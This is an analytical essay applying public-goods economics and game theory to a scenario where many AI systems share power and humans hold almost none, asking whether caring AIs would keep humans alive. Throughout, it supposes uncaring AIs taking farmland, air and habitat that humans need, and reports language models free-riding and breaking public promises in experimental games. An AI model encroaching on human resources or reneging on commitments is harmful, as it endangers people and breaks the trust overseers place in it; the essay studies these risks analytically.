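# Does one caring AI suffice? How the actions of many AI systems combine to decide human survival

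## The question, and the four ways contributions can combine

People who discuss the risk from advanced AI often imagine a single system that gains control of the world, and then ask what that system values. Suppose instead that many AI systems with different values share power, none of them controls everything, and humans hold very little power. Most of the systems are uncaring AIs, which give human survival no weight but do not necessarily want humans dead. A few are caring AIs, which value human survival enough to give up some resources for it, perhaps only a tiny share. The question is whether humans would survive.

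One answer is yes, because keeping humans alive takes only a small share of the resources of anything that owns a good part of a planet, so one rich system that cares a little is enough. Another is no, because a single system that doesn't care could take the land or air that humans need. The two answers rest on different assumptions about how the systems' separate actions combine. Economists have terms for this difference, which they developed to study problems such as flood defence, alliances and disease control. Most, but not all, of these terms apply to AI systems too.

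The answer may depend on what "survive" means. Minimal survival means that a lasting population of humans remains, however small. Broad survival means that most people now alive go on living, on an Earth that can support them. A few thousand people in a sealed habitat, with everyone else dead, would count as minimal survival, though almost anyone would call it a catastrophe. The two outcomes require different amounts of resources, and probably also require different numbers of AI systems to cooperate. Caring AIs may also differ in which outcome they aim for. One that values the continuation of the species could be satisfied with the habitat.

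### Survival as a public good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that a public good, in the economists' sense, is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her doing so does not dim it for him. National defence is the usual large example. Goods with neither property, such as food, clothes and flats, are private goods.

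For the caring AIs, human survival fits the definition. If two systems each want humans to survive and one of them does what is needed to ensure it, the other gets what it wanted too. The first system cannot withhold the result from the second, and the second's benefit does not reduce the first's. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that such goods benefit both the countries that pay for them and the countries that do not, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. A caring AI would have the same reason to wait for other caring AIs to act.

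The public good here is the fact that humans are alive. The food and land that keep them alive are private goods, since a hectare used for data centres can't also grow wheat. Everyone gets the same amount of the public good, whatever amount they wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that citizens want different levels of national defence but all live with the level that exists. Similarly, a caring AI that wanted eight billion living humans and one that would settle for a thousand must both accept however many there are.

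Whether survival is purely a public good depends on what a caring AI wants. An AI might value being the one who helps, or might want some humans in its own care. Help from another system would not satisfy either desire, so survival would be partly a private good. The definition of a caring AI above excludes such desires, but real systems may have them.

### The four rules

For a long time economists assumed that the amount of a public good is simply the total of what people put in. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that other rules matter in practice. He called such a rule a "social composition function", and kept the name in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985). *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) describes it as the function that aggregates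 individual contributions into an available social total, meaning the amount that everyone gets. It is also called an aggregation technology, which is perhaps a clearer name.

The contribution of the $i$-th AI system is $x_i$, and the resulting amount of the good is $X$. In an invented example, three AIs contribute 0, 2 and 5 units, where a unit can be anything that helps.

Under **summation**, the amount is the total of all contributions:

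$$X = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 0 + 2 + 5 = 7$$

Greenhouse gas reduction is the standard case. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that one country's cuts are not enough if the others keep polluting, but every cut counts toward the result, whoever makes it.

Under **best-shot**, the amount is the largest single contribution:

$$X = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 5$$

Hirshleifer's illustration was missile defence. Several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and the outcome depends only on whether the best shot is good enough to destroy it. Once one battery has hit, the other shots add nothing. Econ Focus describes the same situation with an asteroid, where one successful interception protects everyone on Earth. In the numerical example, the AI that contributes 2 has wasted its effort.

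Under **weakest-link**, the amount is the smallest single contribution:

$$X = \min(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 0$$

Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. If the sea rises over the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so whoever builds the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

A **threshold good** exists only if contributions reach a set level $c$. As a formula it is a step function:

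$$X = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge c \\ 0 & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 + x_3 < c \end{cases}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that Bob and Sally can build only if their payments together cover its cost. If three AIs contribute 0, 2 and 5 units, their total of 7 is enough to produce the good if the threshold is 6, but not if it is 8. Some thresholds count contributors instead of units. These three AIs would meet a threshold of two contributors but not three.

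The rules also differ in which system could affect the result by changing its contribution. The next table shows the effect of adding one unit to the lowest contribution and, separately, one unit to the highest.

| Rule | Amount with 0, 2, 5 | Amount with 1, 2, 5 | Amount with 0, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Best-shot | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Weakest-link | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold, level 8 | 0 (absent) | 1 (present) | 1 (present) |

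Under best-shot, anyone who wants to help humans should work on the most generous system, and under weakest-link, on the least generous one. Under summation, it makes no difference which system gives the extra unit. With a threshold good, the extra unit helps only when the total is just short of the threshold. If the threshold had been 6, the original 7 units would already have met it, and neither change would have mattered.

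Real cases blend these rules. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the Berkeley economist Hal Varian, uses city walls to show how easily one rule becomes another. The defence follows summation if the strength of a single wall depends on all the builders' combined work. It follows weakest-link if the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, and best-shot if there are several walls and only the highest matters. Knowing that a good is "defence" therefore doesn't settle which rule applies, because that depends on how the defence is built.

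Hirshleifer gives a formula for the ground between summation and weakest-link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, attach a weight to each, and add them up:

$$X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Ix_I$$

If every weight is 1, this is summation. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, it is weakest-link, and if the largest has all the weight, it is best-shot. Between summation and weakest-link, the weights descend, so low contributions count for more than high ones but don't completely determine the result. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the three AIs produce 0 + 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 units, compared with 7 under summation and 0 under weakest-link. These in-between cases may be the realistic ones for human survival. An AI that takes a tenth of the world's farmland does more harm than a restrained neighbour does good, but it does not necessarily kill everyone.

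Varian uses one rule to combine the efforts into a single figure and a second function to turn that figure into a probability that the system works. Survival also needs this second function, because lasting survival does not rise in proportion to supplies such as food. Minimal survival in particular has a threshold below which the population dies out. This threshold can be combined with any of the first three rules. If humans need 4 units, the example group provides enough under summation (7) and best-shot (5), but not under weakest-link (0). If they need 6, it provides enough only under summation.

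Michael Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, raised an objection to the island story that bears on the difference between minimal and broad survival. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, he points out that a worried owner can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland boundary. He takes a square island with two owners, one holding the western half and one the eastern. Each half has a coast as long as two sides of the square. An owner who also dykes the dividing line builds three lengths instead of two. For one and a half times the cost, he stays dry whatever his neighbour does, so his safety no longer depends on the weakest link. Separate provision is wasteful, though. If the neighbour then dykes his own coast and relies on the existing inland dyke, the two build five lengths between them, where a joint sea wall would have taken four.

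A sealed habitat for a few thousand humans is a dyke of this kind. A caring AI might build one alone, using more resources per person, and so secure minimal survival even if the other systems ruin the rest of the planet. Broad survival is more like keeping the whole island dry, which still depends on the low stretches of coast. The comparison makes the caring AI's task look somewhat easier than it may be, because another AI system, unlike the sea, might have a use for the land behind the dyke.

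### Supply, abstention and protection

Human survival has parts, and different parts may well follow different rules among the four. The economists' typology does not include the following split, which is an addition for the AI case.

Supply means giving humans what they need to live, such as food, energy and habitat. Abstention means not attacking humans or encroaching on them. To encroach is to use land, energy, air or matter in a way that removes what humans need to live. An AI can encroach without ill will, as a builder can drain a pond without thinking about the frogs. Protection means stopping other AI systems from encroaching or attacking.

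Humans need supply in any case. They also need either abstention by every AI or protection good enough to stop the AIs that don't abstain. How much supply they need depends on the kind of survival. People on an intact Earth can mostly feed themselves if the AIs leave them the soil, water and sunlight, so broad survival could need little supply and a great deal of abstention. Survival in a sealed habitat on a ruined planet needs little abstention but a great deal of supply, because somebody has to run the machines.

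In the example of the three AIs, if humans need 4 units of supply and one provider can feed everyone, supply follows something like best-shot, and the system that gives 5 is enough. If the same figures measure restraint, the first AI shows none. If a single encroacher is enough to kill humans, abstention follows weakest-link, and the combined level of restraint is 0. The same three systems, with the same dispositions, would therefore keep humans fed but still let them die. Labelling survival "best-shot" based only on supply would lead to the opposite prediction from labelling it "weakest-link" based only on abstention. Both labels would be mistaken, although each would rest on a correct observation about one part of survival.

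Protection is even harder to put under a single label, because it also depends on the encroacher's effort, which none of the four formulas includes. Five units of defence may be enough against one encroacher but useless against another. When Varian adds an attacker to his model, he makes success depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's.

Human affairs split in the same way. Barrett's 2010 book *Why Cooperate?* gives the fullest list, sorting global public goods into five categories. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-run consequences of AI, reprints his table. The shortened version below adds a last column, an interpretation that is not Barrett's, which compares his categories with the four rules.

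| Barrett's category | Supply depends on | Some of his examples | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort, by one country or a group | Asteroid defence, peacekeeping, suppressing an outbreak at its source | Best-shot |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Weakest-link |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation, ozone layer protection | Summation |
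| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation | Varies |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time or for oil tankers | Threshold, in the number who join |

Controlling infectious disease falls into two categories, depending on the task. Stopping an outbreak where it starts is a single best effort, because one competent team can do it. Eradicating the disease is a weakest-link good, because the last country with cases can reinfect the rest. Peace also divides by task, in a way even closer to the division proposed here for survival. Peacekeeping, which resembles protection, is a single best effort, while not using nuclear weapons, which resembles abstention, is mutual restraint.

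Mutual restraint describes what each contributor does, which is hold back, while the other categories in the table describe how contributions combine. It leaves open how much harm one defector does. Restraint in burning coal adds up country by country, so one country that burns more makes things somewhat worse for everyone. Restraint in using nuclear weapons might fail all at once with a single use. Calling the abstention of AI systems "mutual restraint" is therefore correct, but it does not settle the disputed question of how much harm one defector can do.

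### The typology applied to AI, with states as the contributors

AI Impacts applied Barrett's categories to "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligent AI deployed for the benefit of humanity. It assumed that governments drive the development, because Barrett's framework concerns the incentives of governments. The technical part of the problem, which includes giving an AI the intended values and keeping control of it, is a "single best effort" good. A single country might find it worthwhile to pay for all of this work, as with asteroid defence. The other part is a "mutual restraint" good, which requires that no government seize the benefits of superintelligence for its own country or allies. AI Impacts is fairly hopeful about the technical part, provided that countries are not racing each other, and more worried about restraint. Its example of successful restraint is the taboo on using nuclear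 weapons, which has held since 1945 even when breaking it would have brought a military advantage.

Blomquist, Siegel and others around the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative returned to the question in 2025. Their paper, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, tentatively assigns parts of AI safety to three types. It treats common standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, comparable to the regulation of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The worry is that developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest-link good, since unsafe development in any one country can endanger the others. Breakthroughs in robustness or in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) are a best-shot good, because one team's discovery can serve everyone.

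Both works treat technical discovery as close to best-shot. This is convincing because knowledge is very easy to copy, but it gives little support to a best-shot view of human survival. Someone has to find a proof only once, but people need food, air and safety from attack every year, and a system that provided them last year may no longer be willing or able to.

In both works the contributors are mainly states, along with the companies and institutions under them, and the good is the safety of AI that humans still govern. No published work appears to classify human survival when the AI systems themselves are the contributors. Assigning supply, abstention and protection to the four types is therefore reasoning by analogy, and should carry less weight than a result about countries or about people in an experiment.

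Part of the analogy between countries and AI systems holds well. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force stresses that there is no world government to supply a global public good or force countries to supply it, so any arrangement among countries has to enforce itself. Many AI systems with no authority above them would be in the same position. The tools countries rely on, such as treaties and norms, may or may not have counterparts among AIs.

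The analogy is weakest on who has a stake. Every state has citizens who would suffer if AI safety failed, so every state that contributes also benefits, even if some care less than others. With AI systems, the contributors and the beneficiaries can be different groups. Humans benefit most but have almost nothing to contribute or bargain with. Uncaring AIs gain nothing from the result, though they may have the most to contribute, mainly by not interfering.

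The island story is less reassuring when an uncaring AI is responsible for part of the coast. Economists have expected weakest-link goods to do comparatively well under voluntary provision because an islander who skimps on his dyke floods his own house along with everyone else's, so he gains nothing by leaving the work to his neighbours. An uncaring AI has no house on the island, so it loses nothing by leaving its stretch of coast open.

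## Who contributes under each type: theory and experiments

Caring AIs, unlike uncaring ones, lose something if humans die, but they won't necessarily act. A job that any one of them could do with little effort may go undone because each expects another to do it. The four rules describe which contributions would be enough, but they don't determine whether any system would make them.

Economists usually predict such choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant would do better by changing only its own. Varian uses a simple payoff for this. Participant $i$ values success at $v_i$ and pays $c_i$ for each unit of its own effort $x_i$, and the combined effort $X$ brings success with probability $P(X)$. Its payoff is then

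$$P(X)\,v_i - c_i x_i$$

For a caring AI, $v$ is the amount of resources that human survival is worth to it, so a mildly caring AI has a small $v$. Its decision depends on the ratio of $v$ to $c$, so a system that cares very little may still act if acting uses very few resources.

In an invented example, two caring AIs, A and B, value human survival at $v = 10$ and $v = 5$. Each unit of effort costs $c = 1$, and the chance of failure is $e^{-X}$, so it falls to 37% with one unit of effort, 14% with two and 5% with three. Acting alone, either AI would add effort until any more was not worth the cost, which happens when the chance of failure equals $c/v$. A would stop at 2.3 units, with a 10% chance of failure, and B at 1.6 units, with a 20% chance.

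### Summation

Suppose the efforts add up and A has put in its 2.3 units. The remaining risk is already too low for B to find further effort worthwhile, so B contributes nothing. Varian proves the general result that the participant with the highest ratio of value to cost makes all the effort and everyone else free rides, meaning they enjoy the good without contributing to it.

Adding more caring AIs doesn't change this. Ten copies of A would still put in 2.3 units in total, leaving a 10% chance of failure. If the ten chose their effort for their joint benefit, survival would be worth 100 to the group, and they would put in 4.6 units, leaving a 1% chance of failure. The gap between the effort they make and the effort that would be best for the group therefore grows with their number, as Hirshleifer found in 1983.

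The extreme result, with a single contributor, comes from assuming that every unit of effort is equally burdensome. The standard model, which Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published in 1986, drops that assumption. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) restates the model. Each participant divides its income between its own consumption and gifts to the public good, and wants more of both as it gets richer. The model has exactly one equilibrium, in which several participants may give. Each participant gives less as the total rises.

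This implies, surprisingly, that moving income from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, within limits, because the recipient raises its gift by as much as the other cuts. Shifting resources between two caring AIs that both already contribute would then not help humans. The result doesn't cover a shift from an uncaring AI to a caring one, since the uncaring AI had no gift to cut.

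The order of moves also matters. If A goes first and does nothing, B will provide its 1.6 units. A then has an 80% chance of something worth 10 without doing any work, an expected payoff of 8. If A did the work itself, its expected payoff would be 9 − 2.3 = 6.7. So A does nothing, and the chance of failure rises from 10% to 20%. Varian shows that moving in turn never makes the outcome more reliable than moving at the same time, and can make it less reliable.

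*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* tested this with pairs of people and found that they contributed less in total when they took turns, as the theory predicts. The split between first and second movers differed from the prediction, because second movers sometimes punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest. If caring AIs punished each other this way, the lower contributions would harm humans.

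### Best-shot

Only one participant contributes to a best-shot good in equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley show that there can be several equilibria, each with a different sole contributor. The contributor is therefore not necessarily the participant with the highest ratio of value to cost, as it is in Varian, who treats this case as equivalent to summation. In the example, suppose B has provided its 1.6 units. A can't top this up, because only the largest single effort counts, so it would have to provide a full 2.3 units itself, which would again lower its payoff from 8 to 6.7. A therefore accepts B's weaker effort, and humans face the 20% risk even though a system that cares more was available.

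Cornes and Hartley also show how a transfer of income can solve this problem. In their example, two identical players each have 8 units of income, and each player's payoff is its private consumption times the amount of the public good. If player 1 is the sole contributor, it gives 4 units, and the payoffs are 16 for player 1 and 32 for player 2. If player 1 instead gives 4 units of income to player 2, player 2 becomes rich enough that it will certainly be the one to contribute. It contributes 6 units, and the payoffs rise to 24 for player 1 and 36 for player 2. Caring AIs that could transfer resources might likewise give one AI enough to do the whole job.

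Without transfers or an agreement, identical systems have no way of knowing whose turn it is. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of $n$ players can pay a cost $c$ to provide a good worth $v$ to every player, where $c$ is less than $v$, and one volunteer is enough. Suppose each player declines with probability $q$. Volunteering yields $v - c$ for certain. Declining yields $v$ unless all the $n-1$ others decline too. Players will only leave the matter to chance if the two options are equally good for them:

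$$v - c = v\,(1 - q^{\,n-1}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = (c/v)^{1/(n-1)}$$

The chance that nobody volunteers is the chance that all $n$ decline:

$$q^{\,n} = (c/v)^{n/(n-1)}$$

The next table gives the result when volunteering costs a tenth of what the good is worth to each player.

| Caring AIs | Chance that a given one declines | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
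| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 98% | 9.8% |

More potential rescuers make rescue less likely, but however many there are, the chance that nobody acts stays below $c/v$, which is 10% here. If keeping humans alive required a system to give up only a thousandth of what their survival was worth to it, that chance would stay below 0.1%, and free riding among caring AIs would be a small danger compared with the others humans would face. The danger is large when the systems value human survival only slightly more than what they would give up to secure it. With $c/v$ at 0.9, the chance that nobody acts is 81% with two systems and 89% with ten.

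People do somewhat better than the formula predicts. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) briefly reviews the evidence and reports that experiments confirm each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but typically do not find that the good is provided less often.

The volunteer's dilemma gives each player one chance to act, but a caring AI that sees nobody helping today could still help tomorrow. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff analysed this kind of waiting game in 1984. Each participant knows how much it would lose by acting, but not how much the others would, and holds back in the hope that somebody who would lose less will go first. The participant who would lose the least eventually acts, so the right one does the job, but only after a delay.

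When the good is a bridge, waiting costs some convenience. Humans without food or air may die in the meantime. A simplified calculation, which is not Bliss and Nalebuff's, suggests how much this matters. Suppose $n$ identical caring AIs know one another's costs, humans die out at a constant rate $h$ until somebody helps, and each AI steps in at random at a rate $\lambda$. By waiting a moment longer, an AI saves $c$ if another steps in and loses $v - c$ if humans die. It will be indifferent between acting and waiting when

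$$(n-1)\,\lambda\, c = h\,(v - c)$$

The chance that humans die before anyone acts is $h/(h + n\lambda)$. When $c/v$ is 0.1, it is 5.3% for two systems and 9.1% for ten, compared with 1% and 7.7% when each system had only one chance to act. The rate $h$ cancels out because a faster danger makes every system act sooner, by just enough to leave the risk unchanged. These results assume that help works at once. If a habitat takes two years to build and humans can survive only one year without it, a system that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late to save them.

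### Weakest-link

With a weakest-link good such as the dykes, a participant gains nothing by free riding. Each participant does best by matching the lowest contribution among the others, up to the level it would choose if it were alone. Cornes and Hartley prove that every shared level of effort, from zero up to the lowest of these preferred levels, is an equilibrium. For A and B, that means any shared level between 0 and 1.6 units. A would choose 2.3 if it were alone, but B won't go above 1.6, so anything more from A would be wasted.

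If everyone values the good equally and has the same costs, the highest of these equilibria is also the best joint outcome, whatever the number of participants. This is why economists are optimistic about weakest-link goods, but the reasoning no longer holds once an uncaring AI joins A and B. The uncaring AI values human survival at zero and would choose zero effort if it were alone, so the range of equilibria shrinks from 0–1.6 to the single point 0, even though A and B have little temptation to free ride.

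Worse, A and B now have a reason to stop contributing too. If abstention follows the weakest-link rule and the uncaring AI is already taking the farmland, the farmland that A leaves alone saves nobody, so A might as well use it. This assumes that the uncaring AI loses at least a little by holding back. An AI with no use for the land might leave it alone anyway, and others might pay an uncaring AI to do the same.

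Even when everyone cares, contributing zero remains an equilibrium, and theory alone doesn't show which equilibrium the participants will reach. Turn-taking helps here, although it does harm under summation. The first mover knows that the second will match its contribution up to the level the second prefers, so Varian finds only one equilibrium, the highest. Binding promises may also work. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that players in weakest-link games can get around a lack of trust by committing in advance to match the lowest contribution. AI systems that could read and enforce such contracts might find this easier than people do, but an uncaring AI could follow the same rule and still choose zero.

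People in laboratories often fail to reach the good equilibrium. The classic experiments are in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, use a version with ten players, each of whom picks an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. Everyone earns 10 if all pick 10 and nothing if all pick 0, but if nine pick 10 and one picks 0, the nine each lose 10. Summarizing earlier work, they report that human players end up at a mean effort of about 3 to 4 within five to ten rounds. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about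 what the others will do. Even though nobody in these games wants the group to fail, players have reason to pick a low number if they suspect that one of the nine others will.

Harrison and Hirshleifer compared summation, best-shot and weakest-link in one set of experiments. From theory, they expected the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. When people moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three. When people chose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

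Participants may also be unsure how much the others care. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011, preliminary draft) studies a weakest-link good for which each player knows only its own cost. Players who fear that someone else has a high cost contribute less, because they expect their own effort to be wasted. The next table applies the draft's formulas to a case where costs range from 0 to 1 and average 0.2, and a player with no costs would want 1 unit of the good.

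| Players | Expected amount, costs private | Expected amount, costs known to all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The middle column shows the best equilibrium, though zero is also an equilibrium. Barbieri and Malueg find that if players can tell one another their exact costs before choosing, honesty is an equilibrium and brings them up to the figures in the last column. Honesty is not an equilibrium if they can only say whether conditions are good or bad. Caring AIs that can inspect one another's costs in detail would therefore have an advantage over those that only exchange general assurances.

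### Weaker-link and better-shot

Economists call the goods between summation and weakest-link, such as those with Hirshleifer's descending weights, weaker-link goods. Better-shot goods lie between summation and best-shot, so high contributions count for more. Cornes and Hartley cover the whole range with one formula, here for three participants with equal weights:

$$X = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}x_1^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{3}x_3^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

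The number $\rho$ sets the type. At $\rho = 1$, the formula gives the average contribution, which is summation divided by three. The result approaches the smallest contribution as $\rho$ falls toward minus infinity, and the largest as $\rho$ rises toward infinity.

| Type | Amount with 1, 2, 5 | Amount with 0, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 1 | 0 |
| Weaker-link, $\rho = -1$ | 1.76 | 0 |
| Weaker-link, $\rho = 0.5$ | 2.40 | 1.48 |
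| Summation, $\rho = 1$ | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Better-shot, $\rho = 2$ | 3.16 | 3.11 |
| Best-shot | 5 | 5 |

The right-hand column matters most for human survival. When $\rho$ is negative, a single zero contribution reduces the amount of the good to zero, as under strict weakest-link. When $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, a zero contribution reduces the amount but doesn't bring it to zero. Calling abstention "weaker-link" therefore doesn't show that humans could survive one AI that shows no restraint.

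Weaker-link goods have only one equilibrium, so players don't face the problem of choosing among many, but that equilibrium may be poor. In one of Cornes and Hartley's cases, identical players each have income $w$ and a payoff equal to private consumption times the public good. If the good is strictly weakest-link, the best equilibrium provides $w/2$ of it for any number of players. If the good is very slightly on the weaker-link side, the equilibrium is close to $w/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of players. With an income of 12, the best weakest-link equilibrium is 6, while the near-weakest-link one is about 4 for two players, 2 for five and 1 for eleven.

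In this region, when $\rho$ is low enough, a rise in total contributions also makes each participant's own effort more productive, which leads it to give more. Restraint by one caring AI could then encourage restraint by others, and if one gave up, the others would show less restraint.

Better-shot goods behave much like best-shot ones. Cornes and Hartley show, for a common form of preferences and a high enough $\rho$, that if some group of contributors forms an equilibrium, so does any smaller group taken from it, and the smaller group provides more. When the good is close enough to best-shot, every equilibrium has a single contributor. One system can therefore end up doing everything even when smaller efforts also count.

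### Threshold

Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1984 that a threshold good can have equilibria in which it is provided and others in which it isn't. Suppose at least $k$ players must each pay $c$ for a good worth more than $c$ to each of them. If exactly $k$ pay, none of them gains by dropping out, because the good would no longer be provided, and nobody else gains by paying, because it already is. But if nobody pays and $k$ is at least 2, no player gains by paying alone. The case $k = 1$ is the volunteer's dilemma, and when $k$ equals the number of players, the good is a weakest-link good in which each player either contributes or doesn't.

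*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a well-known 2008 threshold experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Players in groups of six started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for climate protection. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. An equal split would have cost each person €20, or €2 a round.

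*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the equilibria of this game for players who care only about their expected earnings. Everyone paying nothing is an equilibrium whenever the loss is not certain. Raising exactly €120 is also an equilibrium if nobody pays more than €40 times the risk. At a risk of 90%, that cap is €36, so an equal split is an equilibrium, and each player keeps €20 for certain instead of the €4 they could expect if everyone paid nothing. At a risk of 10%, the cap is €4, so six people could raise at most €24, and failure is the only equilibrium.

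People in the experiment did about as well as this suggests when the risk was low, but badly when it was high. No group reached the target at 10% risk, and only about half did at 90%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that most groups missed by a small margin. This is about the worst result possible, because they contributed nearly the full amount and were still exposed to the loss.

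Everyone in that game knew the target. In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew. A known threshold turned the problem into one of coordination and made success "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back although all would do better if everyone contributed.

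A made-up example shows why. Suppose ten players would each lose 20 in a catastrophe, and each unit contributed costs the contributor 1. If the threshold is known and the group has contributed just enough to reach it, a player who withdraws one unit saves 1 but loses 20. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units. One more unit lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 2 to the group but only 0.2 to the contributor, less than the unit costs. If the range were only 10 units wide, the same unit would be worth 2 to the contributor. A player gains from contributing only if the range is narrower than 20 units.

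Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line, which theory predicts. Other experiments agree about known thresholds, and *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when they didn't know even the odds of the possible threshold values. Groups did better when members signaled early that they were willing to pay. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people contribute more when they know a catastrophic threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where it is, than when there is none.

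Nobody knows how much farmland or clean air humans could lose before their numbers collapsed, so several AIs that together used up this margin would probably be in the version of the game where the threshold is uncertain. But they might estimate the threshold much better than humans can, and a caring AI would have a reason to publish a good estimate. The human evidence suggests that talking can't make people care, however. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages between players helped cooperative people keep contributing when the group fell behind, while genuine free riders ignored them.

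### Language models in the same games

Since 2025 researchers have had language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play many of these games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a summation game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pool, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one it puts in, so it keeps more tokens by free riding. The copies could also join an institution whose members reward or punish one another.

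Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the game copies. Some models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering gave much less. For example, o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of its play counted as free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning may work against cooperation. But a year later, Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open models in six games and found that reasoning versions were on average no further from the best group outcome than others, so the effect may be limited to particular models.

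The type of game made a much larger difference. Kumar and colleagues counted 64% of play in the minimum-effort game as close to the best group outcome, compared with 2.4% in the public-goods game. In the public-goods game, each player could keep its tokens or put them into a group or global pool. These results fit the theoretical ranking, with little free riding under weakest-link and a lot under summation. The models seem to have done better than the human groups that drift down to an effort of 3 or 4, perhaps because copies of one model can more safely assume that the others will choose as they do.

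Willing participants can still fail at a weakest-link task by mistake. In one experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a team succeeded only if all ten agents ended with the correct action. Each agent was right 96% of the time, and teams succeeded 69% of the time, close to the 66.5% expected if the agents' errors were independent.

The nearest evidence on the volunteer's dilemma concerns promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading models, which publicly announced what they would do and then chose. In groups of three to ten, they broke their promises in roughly 35% to 41% of cases, with no trend as the groups grew. Some of these broken promises could have left everyone better off, so the figure doesn't measure harm. But a caring AI that didn't act because another had promised to feed the humans would be taking a real risk.

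Language models seem to have trouble agreeing on roles. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) tested people and models in a game that showed players only how the group as a whole was doing. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for models than for people. Some people made the task easier by sticking to one choice for a whole game and letting others adjust, but no model did this.

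Huynh and colleagues ran Milinski's threshold game with five commercial models in October 2026, and their results are the most informative for the survival question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept almost exactly to the equal split, and six copies of it always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so six copies reached the target in only 2% of games. Grok 4.20 contributed about 35 units a game, when 20 would have been enough.

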